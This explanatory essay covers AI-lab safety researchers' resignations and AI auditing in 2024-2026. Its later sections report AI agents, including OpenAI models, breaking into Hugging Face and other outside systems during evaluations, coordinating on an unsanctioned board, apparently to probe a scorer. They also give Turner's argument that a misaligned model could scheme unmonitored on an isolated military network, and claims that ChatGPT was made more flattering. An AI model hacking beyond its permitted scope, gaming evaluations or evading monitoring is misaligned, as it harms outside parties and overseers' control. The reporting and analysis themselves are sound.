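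This directly addresses the gap he had described in 2024. In the example of the two labs, an auditor could tell each lab whether the other was hurrying. That information alone wouldn't make them careful, since each lab gained by hurrying even if it knew its rival was being careful, but it would make a rule or an agreement enforceable. Kahn reports that Brundage also expects pressure from insurers, investors and large customers, who could refuse to deal with an unaudited lab.

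Audits also need less agreement about AI than most safety proposals do. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that they make sense whether AI is an ordinary technology or an unusually dangerous one. He thinks AI gets far less outside scrutiny than technologies that could kill far fewer people in a single accident. For this comparison, he asked several AI systems to score technologies in different ways, and he told readers not to take the details too seriously. He concluded that scrutiny usually either jumps after an accident that kills many people or rises slowly over decades.

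In the April 2026 interview *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's case for auditing whole companies instead of individual models. Brundage had hinted at one reason in his farewell message, where he predicted that OpenAI's internal use of models would become increasingly important. The agents that attacked outside computer systems in 2026 did so while companies were testing them, and an audit limited to finished products could easily miss such a failure.

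After those attacks, outside evaluation quickly became popular. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two California laws, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The chief executives of leading labs committed to outside evaluation, and OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside frontier labs. Brundage had hoped for such measures before a crisis. They followed serious incidents, but not an accident that killed many people, so the change was faster than his historical pattern would suggest.

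Funding is one remaining problem. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both laws, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. AVERI does not plan to turn auditing into a business, and no donor provides a majority of its funds. But one donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and could benefit from more audits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also offered AVERI credits for using their models.

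Qualified auditors are also scarce, because audits need both technical and governance expertise and the labs can offer lucrative jobs to anyone who has it. Brundage proposes building mixed teams from accounting firms, security companies, nonprofits and universities. More auditors would not fix the tests, however. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor can confirm that a lab ran every test it promised, but cannot certify that a model is aligned if, as Adler wrote, nobody knows how to align one.

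A good test achieves little if the company can ignore the result. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) raises the question of whether Congress will pair audits with mandatory fixes for models that fail.

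## Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig: resignations over company values, February 2026

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic on Monday 9 February 2026, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same day. Sharma wrote mostly about how hard it is to live by one's values, and Hitzig about what advertising would do to OpenAI's promises to its users. By the end of the week, the press had combined their resignations into one story about researchers warning about AI. Steven Adler's statement a year earlier that no lab had a solution to alignment fit that story better.

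### Sharma's team at Anthropic

Sharma led the Safeguards Research Team, which Anthropic announced in early 2025 after releasing Constitutional Classifiers. These are filters that screen what users ask a model and what it answers. The team started with ten people, including Sharma. They studied how to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules, and how to automate the search for weaknesses to them. They also worked on monitoring for misuse and for signs that a model was misaligned.

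Anthropic also had a broader Safeguards organisation, which built the systems for deploying models safely and maintained the rules for users. Sharma's researchers worked closely with it and could quickly learn whether their ideas worked in real products. He was therefore in a good position to judge Anthropic's defences against misuse, and could see some of its alignment work too. In his letter, he mentioned the defences only as something he felt lucky to have worked on.

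### What he wrote

Sharma posted his farewell letter to colleagues on X. Later that week he republished it on his Substack as *Why I Left Anthropic*, with its four footnotes and a short note about the reaction. Much of the letter is warm. He thanked his colleagues for their sincerity, kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions, and said he had achieved what he wanted at the company. He was especially proud of his work on "internal transparency mechanisms", meant to help Anthropic live by its values, and of a final project on how AI assistants could "make us less human or distort our humanity".

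Sharma's line "The world is in peril" made headlines. He said the peril came not just from AI or bioweapons but from "a whole series of interconnected crises". He didn't list the other crises. In a footnote he called this the "poly-crisis", a term for crises that feed one another, and recommended a book of philosophy on the subject. He added that humanity seemed to be nearing a threshold where its wisdom must grow as fast as its power to affect the world. That is loosely a claim about pace, but it has no date, refers to no particular AI capability, and would apply just as well to genetic engineering.

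Sharma criticised Anthropic once, in a sentence about how hard it is to let values govern actions. He wrote that he had seen this difficulty in himself, in society, and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". This is a claim about the company's culture, and "constantly" makes it fairly serious. But he did not write that Anthropic had given in to those pressures, or name a promise it had broken. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, a commitment Sharma had not mentioned.

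He also made no claim about alignment research, so a reader could agree with the whole letter whether they believed alignment was nearly solved or hopeless.

Sharma's plans were part of his reason for leaving. He wanted to write in a way that treated poetic and scientific truth as equally valid, perhaps take a poetry degree, and do more coaching and community work. In another footnote, he recalls reading a Mary Oliver poem to three colleagues at a team retreat in August 2024, so the tone of his statement probably surprised his colleagues less than it did the public.

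### The two documents

The footnote to "what matters most" is the most useful part of the letter for anyone trying to check the complaint. In it, Sharma said he had explained the matter more fully in two internal documents. One is called *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*, and the title of the other refers to using transparency and accountability inside Anthropic to strengthen its safety mission. He said he would have liked to share them, but internal confidentiality agreements prevented it.

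So a more specific version of his complaint exists, and it probably concerns how Anthropic plans and holds itself accountable. The second title resembles the transparency work he was proud of, which suggests that Anthropic may have acted on some of his proposals, but a title can't show how serious the problems were. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the documents with any real secrets removed.

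This restriction was also milder than the one in the exit contract Daniel Kokotajlo refused at OpenAI, since Sharma could criticise Anthropic in general terms and tell readers what he was holding back.

### Anthropic's correction and the complaint of vagueness

Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work, and that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The correction was fair, because several reports had overstated his role, including Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry*. But the same article quotes Ethan Perez, a safety leader at Anthropic, calling Sharma's work "critical" to the safety of Anthropic and other labs. The company's statement, as CNN reported it, did not address the pressures Sharma had described.

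Critics of Sharma's letter mainly objected that they could not tell what he meant. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked it at greater length. The objection is a good one, because a board member or regulator who took every word seriously would still not know which decision to examine or what to change.

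Landymore also said that people often use resignations like this to promote their next company, but he conceded that this hardly fits Sharma, who was leaving to study poetry.

In Sharma's defence, he had addressed the letter to colleagues, some of whom had presumably read the two documents, and he said he had not expected it to spread so widely. But he posted it publicly, and other people guessed at the details he had left out. Divya (2026), in *Anthropic AI safety chief steps down, raises concerns about AI future*, noted that people online blamed a conflict between fast product development and safety, but that nothing confirmed this.

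Sharma turned down invitations to explain his resignation on podcasts and news programmes. In his Substack note, he announced a period of silence "to rest, reflect, and integrate" and told readers they would hear from him soon. As of October 2026, he does not appear to have published a fuller account.

### Hitzig's argument about ads in ChatGPT

Hitzig was much more specific than Sharma. She is an economist and published poet who had spent two years at OpenAI, where she helped shape how it built and priced its models and guided early safety policies. Edwards (2026) reports in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* that she resigned on the day OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT. The New York Times published her essay two days later, and DT Next reprinted it as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

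She did not object to advertising as such, since AI is expensive and ads can help pay for it. Her argument went roughly like this:

1. People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, their relationships and their religious doubts, partly because they believed it had no ulterior agenda. The result is an "archive of human candor" without precedent.
2. Advertising that draws on this archive could manipulate people "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".
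3. OpenAI has promised to label ads, place them below ChatGPT's answers and keep them from influencing those answers. She expected the first version to follow these rules.
4. Once the company depends on ad revenue, it will have a strong incentive to override them.

She cited Facebook as evidence for the last step. Facebook had promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later scrapped the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes the company had presented as giving users more control had made private information public. She blamed gradual pressure from an advertising business that rewarded engagement, the time and attention people give a product.

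Facebook is a close comparison because it also held a great deal of personal information and offered a free service to a huge audience. Its example shows that promises of this kind can erode, but one company's example can't show how likely OpenAI's promises are to erode.

Hitzig thought the erosion might already have begun. She wrote that OpenAI's principles forbade it to optimise engagement solely for ad revenue, but that according to press reports it was already optimising for daily users, probably by making ChatGPT more flattering. She linked this to users' dependence on chatbots and to psychiatrists' reports of "chatbot psychosis". Sharma had studied the same problem in his research on sycophancy and on how assistants affect their users.

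This part of her argument both supports and weakens her case. If OpenAI was chasing daily users before it ran any ads, ads are not the only source of the incentive, and removing them would not remove it, because any company that wants to grow has a reason to keep its users coming back. The word "solely" also gives OpenAI a lot of latitude, because it could nearly always cite another reason for raising engagement.

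Most of Hitzig's argument is about leadership. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* presents the essay that way, and trustworthy leaders with unlimited money would have little reason to break the rules. Her point about the missing tools is technical, because replacing OpenAI's executives would not teach anyone how to detect subtle manipulation in a private conversation.

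Hitzig was describing a case where the developer may want something that is bad for the user, not claiming that AI will escape human control. Better alignment methods would not settle whose wishes come first in such a case.

### Her alternatives

Hitzig rejected the idea that OpenAI had to choose between ads that exploit people and prices that exclude them. She took the second danger seriously, and pointed out that the top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month. She proposed three ways to avoid both:

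- Businesses that use AI to do work they once paid people for could pay a surcharge, which would subsidise free or cheap access for everyone else. American phone companies already contribute to a fund that keeps services affordable in rural areas.
- OpenAI could keep the ads but submit to a board with binding authority over which conversations it may use for targeting. Independent experts would sit on it alongside representatives of the users. Her precedents were German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, and Meta's Oversight Board, whose effectiveness she admitted people had questioned.
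- A trust or cooperative could control users' data, with a legal duty to act in their interests. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, decide case by case whether researchers may see their health records.

The surcharge would be hard for one company to adopt alone, because its business customers could move to a competitor. The phone fund works because the law makes every carrier pay into it. A data trust would protect the archive but would not stop OpenAI from making ChatGPT more flattering. The board seems to fit her argument best, because she feared that OpenAI would override its own rules, and a board with binding powers could prevent that. The board would need authority over engagement as well as data to deal with everything she described.

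### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI did not immediately respond when CNN asked about the essay. When it announced its ad plans in January, it had promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would never sell conversations to advertisers. Users could also turn off personalised ads. The promise not to sell conversations still allows OpenAI to use them itself to choose which ads to show, which was closer to Hitzig's concern.

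OpenAI argues that ads pay for wider access. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, they help fund the free and cheaper versions, and people who dislike them can buy a more expensive plan or accept fewer free messages a day. Altman had called ads a "last resort" in 2024, but a week before Hitzig's essay he defended them against a Super Bowl commercial in which Anthropic attacked the idea, a dispute described in Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. He called the commercial deceptive and said ads would keep ChatGPT available for free.

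Hitzig agreed about access, so the disagreement is over whether OpenAI will keep its rules and whether anyone could tell if it didn't. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can see a label on an ad, but without access to the training data they cannot check whether OpenAI has tilted the answer above it towards a product. In letters published by his office, Senator Markey warned that chatbots could work ads into the conversation itself, where they might look like any other reply.

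On 26 March OpenAI reported that it had seen no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people were dismissing the ads. It planned to expand the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These early results do little to answer Hitzig, who had expected the first version to go well. Trust is also a poor measure of manipulation, since manipulated people tend not to notice. A better test of her prediction would be whether OpenAI loosens its rules as ads bring in more of its income.

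### Tom Cunningham and OpenAI's economic research

Hitzig wrote that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. Tom Cunningham, another economist at the company, had reached a similar view five months earlier but did not say so publicly.

Cunningham left in September 2025. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the start of a later WIRED article on the reasons. Four people told the magazine that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. In an internal farewell message, Cunningham wrote of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. DigiconAsia's *Economist’s real reason for resignation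 from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) adds that the sources described scaled-back studies of which jobs are vulnerable.

According to *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, Briefly's short summary of the WIRED article, OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its research to include AI's benefits and its effects on society. Widening the scope doesn't rule out what Cunningham alleged, because a team can study more subjects and still struggle to publish unfavorable findings about one of them.

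The sources were anonymous and Cunningham declined to comment, so the account is second-hand, but it fits what other former staff had said openly. Kokotajlo had complained of a chilling effect on research into the risks of AGI, and Miles Brundage had found the limits on publishing too tight. Cunningham worked on jobs and the economy, which suggests the problem, if the sources are right, went beyond research on catastrophic risks. An example of a finished paper that OpenAI blocked would make the case much stronger.

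His complaint is mainly a resource claim, because his team lacked the freedom to publish, which leaders willing to accept awkward findings could have provided. He now works at METR, and METR's *Tom Cunningham* lists recursive self-improvement among the things he models there.

### How the press merged the claims

CNN opened its report by quoting Sharma on peril and Hitzig on manipulation, and described both as part of a wave of people "loudly ringing the alarm bell". It said some of those leaving had warned that their companies were moving too fast, though neither Sharma nor Hitzig had written that. CNN also covered two cofounders of Elon Musk's company xAI, while acknowledging that their reasons for leaving were unclear, and Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI safety executive who had opposed sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI had fired her over an allegation of discrimination, which she denied.

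Several outlets also changed what the two had claimed. Some articles, such as The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic*, presented Sharma's worry as narrower and more about AI than it was. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* turned his letter into an accusation against Anthropic.

| Outlet | Its version | What the person wrote |
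|---|---|---|
| CNN | Hitzig said "the technology" has a potential for manipulating users | Advertising built on users' private conversations has that potential |
| Global News | Sharma's crises range from bioterrorism to the industry's sycophancy | Sycophancy was a subject he had researched, and he did not call it a crisis |
| The Independent | Sharma was worried about the dangers posed by AI | The peril is "not just from AI" |
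| The Decoder | Sharma suggested that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles | The company constantly faces pressure, with no comparison to its past |

CNN's change is the most misleading because it turned a complaint about a business decision into a claim about AI itself. OpenAI could end the danger Hitzig described by dropping the ads or keeping them away from users' conversations, but no decision about advertising would remove a danger in the technology.

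Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasted Hitzig's concrete warning with Sharma's "vague, unnamed crisis". The South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) accepted that people would treat a safeguards leader's departure as a signal, but complained that people too often jumped from "signal" to "scandal". A later column, La Estrella de Panamá's *El irresistible llamado*, described Sharma's argument as more philosophical than technical.

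The two resignations were still being grouped together in September, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. The summary above the Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) described earlier resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI as "tied to safety concerns". That is true if "safety" includes advertising and office culture, but many readers will have taken it to mean concerns about catastrophe.

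Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in early February 2026, did warn plainly of catastrophe, but not in protest. VKTR's *A World in Peril* quotes him on the risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI, which he described while announcing his new job as head of preparedness at OpenAI.

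## Alex Turner's departure from Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract, July 2026

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026, after Google agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work. Like Zoë Hitzig, he resigned over a business decision, but he had first spent months trying to prevent it from inside the company. He published a long account of the attempt, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, on his website on 15 July, and a shorter one in Transformer.

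Turner had worked on technical AI safety at Google DeepMind for about two and a half years. In a podcast interview from that summer, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Shapira credits him with helping to pioneer steering vectors. These are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts, which researchers add while the model runs to change its behaviour without retraining it. Turner's PhD thesis was about how to stop AI systems from seeking power. He was an expert on alignment but not on military contracts, and he consulted specialists in military and surveillance law during his campaign.

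### The campaign inside Google

The campaign was initially about immigration enforcement. In January 2026, officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department. In February he emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud to ask them to stop the sales, but none replied.

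Later that month the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its contract terms against lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and to accept "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused. The government labelled it a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued. Senior managers at Google DeepMind assured Turner that Google would never sign such a deal, but he wrote a memo arguing that it probably would.

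Turner thought Google could easily withstand the loss of 100 ordinary engineers but not of a few stars, so he focused on Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a co-lead of the Gemini models. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal without red lines. In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit, as Turner had urged him to.

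The New York Times later reported that the Google signatures on that brief had made some officials more wary of relying on the company. This is the best evidence that Turner's campaign had any effect, since he had recruited Dean and several other signatories.

### The 25-page alternative

Turner expected that if Google's leaders were willing to negotiate, they would need something more specific than "don't sign a bad deal". In March he used vacation days to write 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules, built around two standards:

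- Google's AI would not go into systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack. Defences against incoming munitions, logistics and research would be exempt.
- Google's AI would not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already specific subjects of an investigation.

A neutral auditor would check compliance with the weapons standard. If the government insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal memos behind each intended use and decline any use that failed the standards. Seven senior employees would advise on contracts. Management could overrule them, but would have to disclose having done so to Google's AI staff in a yearly report.

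The proposal made some concessions to its likely opponents. The cloud division would get two of the seven seats, and no review could delay a deal by more than 10 days. But the plan depended on a sympathetic Chief Scientist, who would appoint the reviewers. Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean head the group himself, but Dean did not take up the idea. Dean had left Google by early August, according to a later note in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Turner had partly allowed for this, because the plan needed a reasonable Chief Scientist only long enough to appoint the first reviewers.

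On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them passed him on to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave him an assessment.

A Google spokesperson later told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. Both accounts could be accurate, since the company was receptive in a way if junior staff listened with interest. But the spokesperson's statement does little to address the complaint that nobody with authority had responded before Google signed.

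Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He wanted Google to be ready to walk away, and hoped an early refusal might lead to a joint position with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What Google signed

News of the deal broke on 27 April. That day, more than 600 employees had sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to reject all classified work. In the letter, quoted by Common Dreams, they argued that this was the only way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with inhumane uses of AI. Turner signed it, although he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong line to draw. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, named Google among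 eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

According to press reports quoted in Turner's essay, the contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

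In a statement that May, Google replied that it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner answered that these commitments aren't binding, and he repeated the point in October in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026).

Google's reply does not rebut Turner, because a company can sincerely oppose a use of its product and still sell it under a contract that allows that use. Assuming the reported wording is complete, Google would have little recourse if the Pentagon ignored the "should not" clause. The word "lawful" adds little protection because, as Turner points out, surveillance law was not written with AI in mind and leaves a good deal of mass analysis legal.

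Google would also struggle to find out about a breach. Managers had reassured staff that the Pentagon would only get API access, which normally means that a customer sends requests to the provider's computers, where the provider can scan them. Turner considers this reassurance misleading. He guesses that Google installs servers inside an isolated military network and sees none of the traffic. This is plausible, because the military is unlikely to send secret plans to a company's ordinary data centres.

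The main weakness in Turner's case is that the public knows the contract only through press reports, which may have omitted a stronger clause. Google could show whether one exists by publishing the relevant terms.

Turner also acknowledges evidence that Google's ethics reviews sometimes stop military projects. In February the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg saw. He objects that a review can weigh benefits against harms only if Google knows what the AI is for, and under an "all lawful use" contract it may never find out.

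### Hassabis and the seat at the table

Hassabis has said that the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind ruled out any military use of its technology. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), Hassabis coauthored the February 2025 post that announced new principles without those prohibitions and cited global competition for AI leadership.

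In a later interview, Hassabis said that the principles had not changed. He argued that the company needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and democratic values might not win out. In his view, the basic principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

Turner replies that people adopt principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them later, and that a promise to weigh each case does not prevent this. He is right that something changed, since an explicit ban disappeared. But Hassabis's reason for the change needs a separate answer, because a rule from 2018 might have become a bad one by 2025. Turner's best response is that even someone who wants a strong American military could have allowed the Pentagon some uses and refused others, as Turner proposed.

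Turner and Hassabis also disagree about governance in general. Hassabis once tried to negotiate a semi-independent structure for DeepMind, but Pichai refused. Hassabis later told his biographer that even a governance board would probably make the wrong decision in a crisis. He thought it better to earn trust and be involved in the decision when a safety question came up. Turner answers that an executive in that position faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. He thinks the contract shows how little influence Hassabis's involvement gave him.

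One contract can't prove that Hassabis's position is useless, and Turner more or less admits this when he says that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Influence over contracts is also different from influence over research. Rohin Shah, who runs AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that company safety teams probably do the most to make AI systems technically safe, which could be true even if nobody on his team can stop a sale.

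Turner's guess that Dean never threatened to resign is less well supported. He reasons that such a threat would have won at least some binding terms, yet he also believes the Pentagon would have refused the terms he wrote himself. OpenAI reportedly got firmer terms than Google, so some concession may have been possible, but Dean could have threatened to resign and still won nothing. Turner withholds the details of their lunch and tells readers to discount what they cannot verify.

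Turner is more persuasive about the 2018 pledge, which Hassabis also signed. Selling a general-purpose model to an army is not obviously the same as supporting autonomous weapons, and signatories could reasonably disagree about when a sale counts as support. Turner asks them to explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, renounce it, or quit, any of which would be more honest than silence. He welcomed Dean's departure as honouring the pledge, but noted that no public information connects it to the Pentagon deal.

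### Whether alignment played a part

Turner attributes his resignation to a decision by Google's leaders. He says they chose to sign the Pentagon contract and could have refused, as Anthropic's leaders did, although government pressure made refusal harder.

Turner made one partly technical argument in July, in an appendix on whether the deal affects the risk of human extinction. He considers reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, one of the best ways to catch a deceptive model. He argued that on an isolated military network, by default, nobody with the right training would be reading it, so a misaligned model could scheme with little oversight and with access to powerful people and infrastructure.

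The technical part of this argument is that researchers have few better ways to detect deception. The lack of trained military monitors is a resource problem, which Turner hopes the armed forces will fix with help from the government's AI testing centre. He presents the danger as a further consequence of the deal and never suggests in the essay that it made him resign.

Turner has become much more hopeful about alignment. He told Shapira that in late 2021 he put the chance of doom at 80–85% if people developed AGI. In early 2022 he met Quintin Pope, a fellow researcher at Oregon State University, whose arguments made him reconsider how hard alignment was. He has since published detailed disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that alignment is extremely difficult. In the interview, posted by early August 2026, he said technical alignment had "gone pretty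 awesome", but he also thought companies were developing AI too quickly, and he would not call what they were doing safe.

The interview's title gives his P(doom), a loose term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, as 25%. He can be this pleased with the research and still see that much risk, because good progress can still be too slow, and a company under pressure may not use the methods that exist.

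Turner's growing optimism about alignment doesn't explain his departure and was, if anything, a reason to continue the work. He says he began to think about leaving in February, when he realised Google would probably sign the Pentagon contract, and that he would have stayed a few more months if it had not. He had also wondered whether he could do better safety work elsewhere, but he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and left without another job.

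By October he was talking mostly about the pace of AI development. He told NDTV that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down, and that he shared Hassabis's latest expectation of AGI within two to three years. In a speech on 23 October, he gave a one-in-three chance that AI would kill humanity within 10 years, according to the tabloid RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). The title reporting his August figure gave no time limit, and that figure may have covered different outcomes, so the two numbers don't prove that he had grown more worried.

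NDTV also asked Turner why safety researchers were leaving the labs, and he pointed to agents that "go rogue", referring to the Hugging Face breach. That happened in July, a month after his last day, so it can't have been one of his own reasons for leaving.

### Other departures from Google, and the other labs

René Mayrhofer, Google's director for Android platform security, resigned over the same contract in June. Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) quotes his farewell note, which also accused management of quietly giving up its goal of carbon neutrality. Because he worked on phone security, his resignation adds evidence about Google's leadership but not about AI safety work.

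Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in protest in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) attributes her decision to existing military contracts, not to fear of an AI apocalypse. The BBC spoke to several other workers who had recently resigned from Google DeepMind or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

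Military work had divided the company for years. In 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google abandoned the project. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* (2024) reports that about 200 people at Google DeepMind, some 5% of its staff, signed a letter against military contracts in May 2024. The 2026 letter to Pichai had far fewer signatures than the 2018 petition. Refusing was also riskier for Google in 2026, because the government had just punished Anthropic.

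Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind by June 2024, signed that month's Right to Warn letter, which was about AI companies in general. The statements by Turner, Mayrhofer and Liguori are about Google, so they aren't evidence of how xAI or Meta treats its safety staff. xAI accepted Pentagon terms similar to Google's, according to Fortune (2026). It is unclear why the two xAI cofounders who left in February 2026 did so. In October, Turner mentioned Meta and Elon Musk's AI business as companies that might continue even if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped.

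## Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh: model builders who left Anthropic in 2026

Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh, who both worked on capabilities, left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026. Coxon's resignation is still relevant to the state of alignment because safety staff who stayed at Anthropic replied to him publicly, and their replies were more specific about alignment than his posts. That November, Zarkesh tried to explain in an open letter to his former colleagues how a company that fears AI came to speed up its development.

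### The summer of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next action and carries it out. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that two of its advanced models had compromised parts of the platform's production systems during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which investigated the breach, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that OpenAI did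 not notice the attack while it was happening.

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that three versions of Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during its own cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in the week Coxon resigned. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that the company blamed both the flawed test setups and the models' reckless reasoning. Reckless reasoning is an alignment problem, which engineers can't fix as quickly as they can disconnect a test from the internet.

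That July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Nolan counts more than 1,300 signatories, while other reports give more than 1,100. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Anthropic cofounders and OpenAI's chief scientist among them. Anthropic had made a similar request in June, calling for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*).

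OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated the incidents. But on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model.

### Coxon's seven posts

Coxon, who was 27, had done pretraining research for about three years, nearly all of it at OpenAI. The Free Press Journal describes him as a core contributor to GPT-4o and says he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. It also says, without naming a source, that he had switched to safety research a week before he left.

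Coxon posted his thread on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time. He began by claiming that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He then wrote that there would soon be superhuman systems able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". His job let him see that models were still improving, but that alone doesn't show they will be able to do all of this soon.

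His most widely quoted claim was that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that executives who sound measured in the press had expressed fear in private. He could report first-hand what colleagues had told him, but this doesn't show that they were right. His wording also leaves the probability open, since "could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 50% one.

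Coxon then explained why people with such fears keep building. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Steven Adler had described a similar race in general terms when he left OpenAI, but Coxon was describing a company he had just worked for. His complaint about Anthropic is also unusual because he accused its staff of neither ignorance nor bad faith.

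He wrote less about alignment itself. He objected to companies trying to "speedrun alignment" without extraordinary confidence that no better course was available, and asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". His question implies that nobody has such an understanding, but he did not say how far away it was or whether more research would provide it. He doubted that the world was "on track" to prevent a global race, and thought that preventing one might take a temporary ban on improving models. He was more hopeful about agreements between American labs, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made easier to reach.

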